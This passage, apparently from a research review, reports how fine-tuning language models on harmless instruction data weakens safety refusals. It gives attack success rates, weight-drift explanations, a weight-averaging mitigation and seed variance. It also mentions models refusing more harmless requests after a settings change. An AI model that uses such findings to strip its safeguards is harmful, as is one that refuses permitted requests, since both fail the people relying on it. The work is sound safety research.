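| Llama-2-7B | 16.0% → 4.6% | 57.5% → 48.9% | 80.5% → 74.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.5% → 13.3% | 83.1% → 66.7% | 88.6% → 80.0% |
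| Phi-3-3B | 49.0% → 18.3% | 80.0% → 65.7% | 82.9% → 77.6% |

The same 15,000 or so examples therefore did very different amounts of damage. For Qwen, the change of settings cut the ASR on plain requests by about four fifths, but it helped much less with jailbreaks. The models also answered fewer harmless requests, so part of the improvement may come from a greater tendency to refuse anything that looks suspicious.

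Kim and colleagues attribute this to how far training moves the weights. Models whose weights had moved further from the original tended to have a higher ASR. When the researchers added random noise to the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat, refusals disappeared well before its general performance did. Random noise can't overlap with harmful prompts, so a large enough change to the weights can evidently weaken refusals by itself.

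They also proposed keeping a running average of the weights during training:

$$\bar\theta_t = \beta\,\bar\theta_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\theta_t$$

where $\theta_t$ are the weights after step $t$ and $\beta$ is the share that the old average keeps. With $\beta = 0.25$, this brought Llama's ASR after Dolly training down to 2.70%. But at that value, three quarters of the average comes from the latest weights, so the result should be almost identical to ordinary training. The published formula probably leaves out part of the method, perhaps a step that feeds the average back into training.

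Their own results also show that the choice of data matters. Fine-tuning the same Llama model on 15,000 examples from ORCA, another instruction dataset, gave an ASR of 0%, and 50,000 examples gave 0.19%. Hsiung and colleagues' explanation would predict the opposite, since ORCA was the most similar of the three datasets to a public safety dataset. But its similarity score was only 0.013, compared with 0.005 for Alpaca and 0.002 for Dolly. Kim and colleagues doubt that similarity alone explains the difference.

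### Random seeds and a model's own answers

Even with the same data and settings, the random seed affects the result. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on 14,624 examples each from Dolly and Alpaca, with five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. They then tested the models on 440 harmful requests. The largest gap between seeds was for Llama after four passes through Dolly, where it complied with 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. Cao and colleagues saw even larger differences between seeds in some of their 138 models.

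A nine-point gap is as large as many of the effects that researchers attribute to data, so comparing datasets with only one run each can be misleading. Fine-tuning still substantially increased compliance in every combination that Fraser and colleagues tested, so chance affected only how large the increase was.

They also tested whether fine-tuning weakens refusals regardless of content. They kept the questions from Dolly and Alpaca but replaced the answers with Llama's own, then fine-tuned Llama on the result. Refusals weakened far less than with the original answers, and after one pass through the Dolly questions the model was slightly safer than before fine-tuning. Because the requests and settings were the same in both cases, the difference must have come from the answers and can't be explained by the requests' similarity to harmful prompts.

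This result also suggests that the explanations based on data and on settings overlap. A model predicts its own answers well, so training on them produces small errors and changes the weights little. Unfamiliar answers produce larger errors and therefore larger changes, which a high learning rate increases further. To test whether the kind of data matters beyond this, researchers could train one model on each of two datasets until the weights have moved equally far, then compare ASR. Pandey and colleagues used a related control, stopping every run at the same training error, but this doesn't guarantee that the weights moved equally far.
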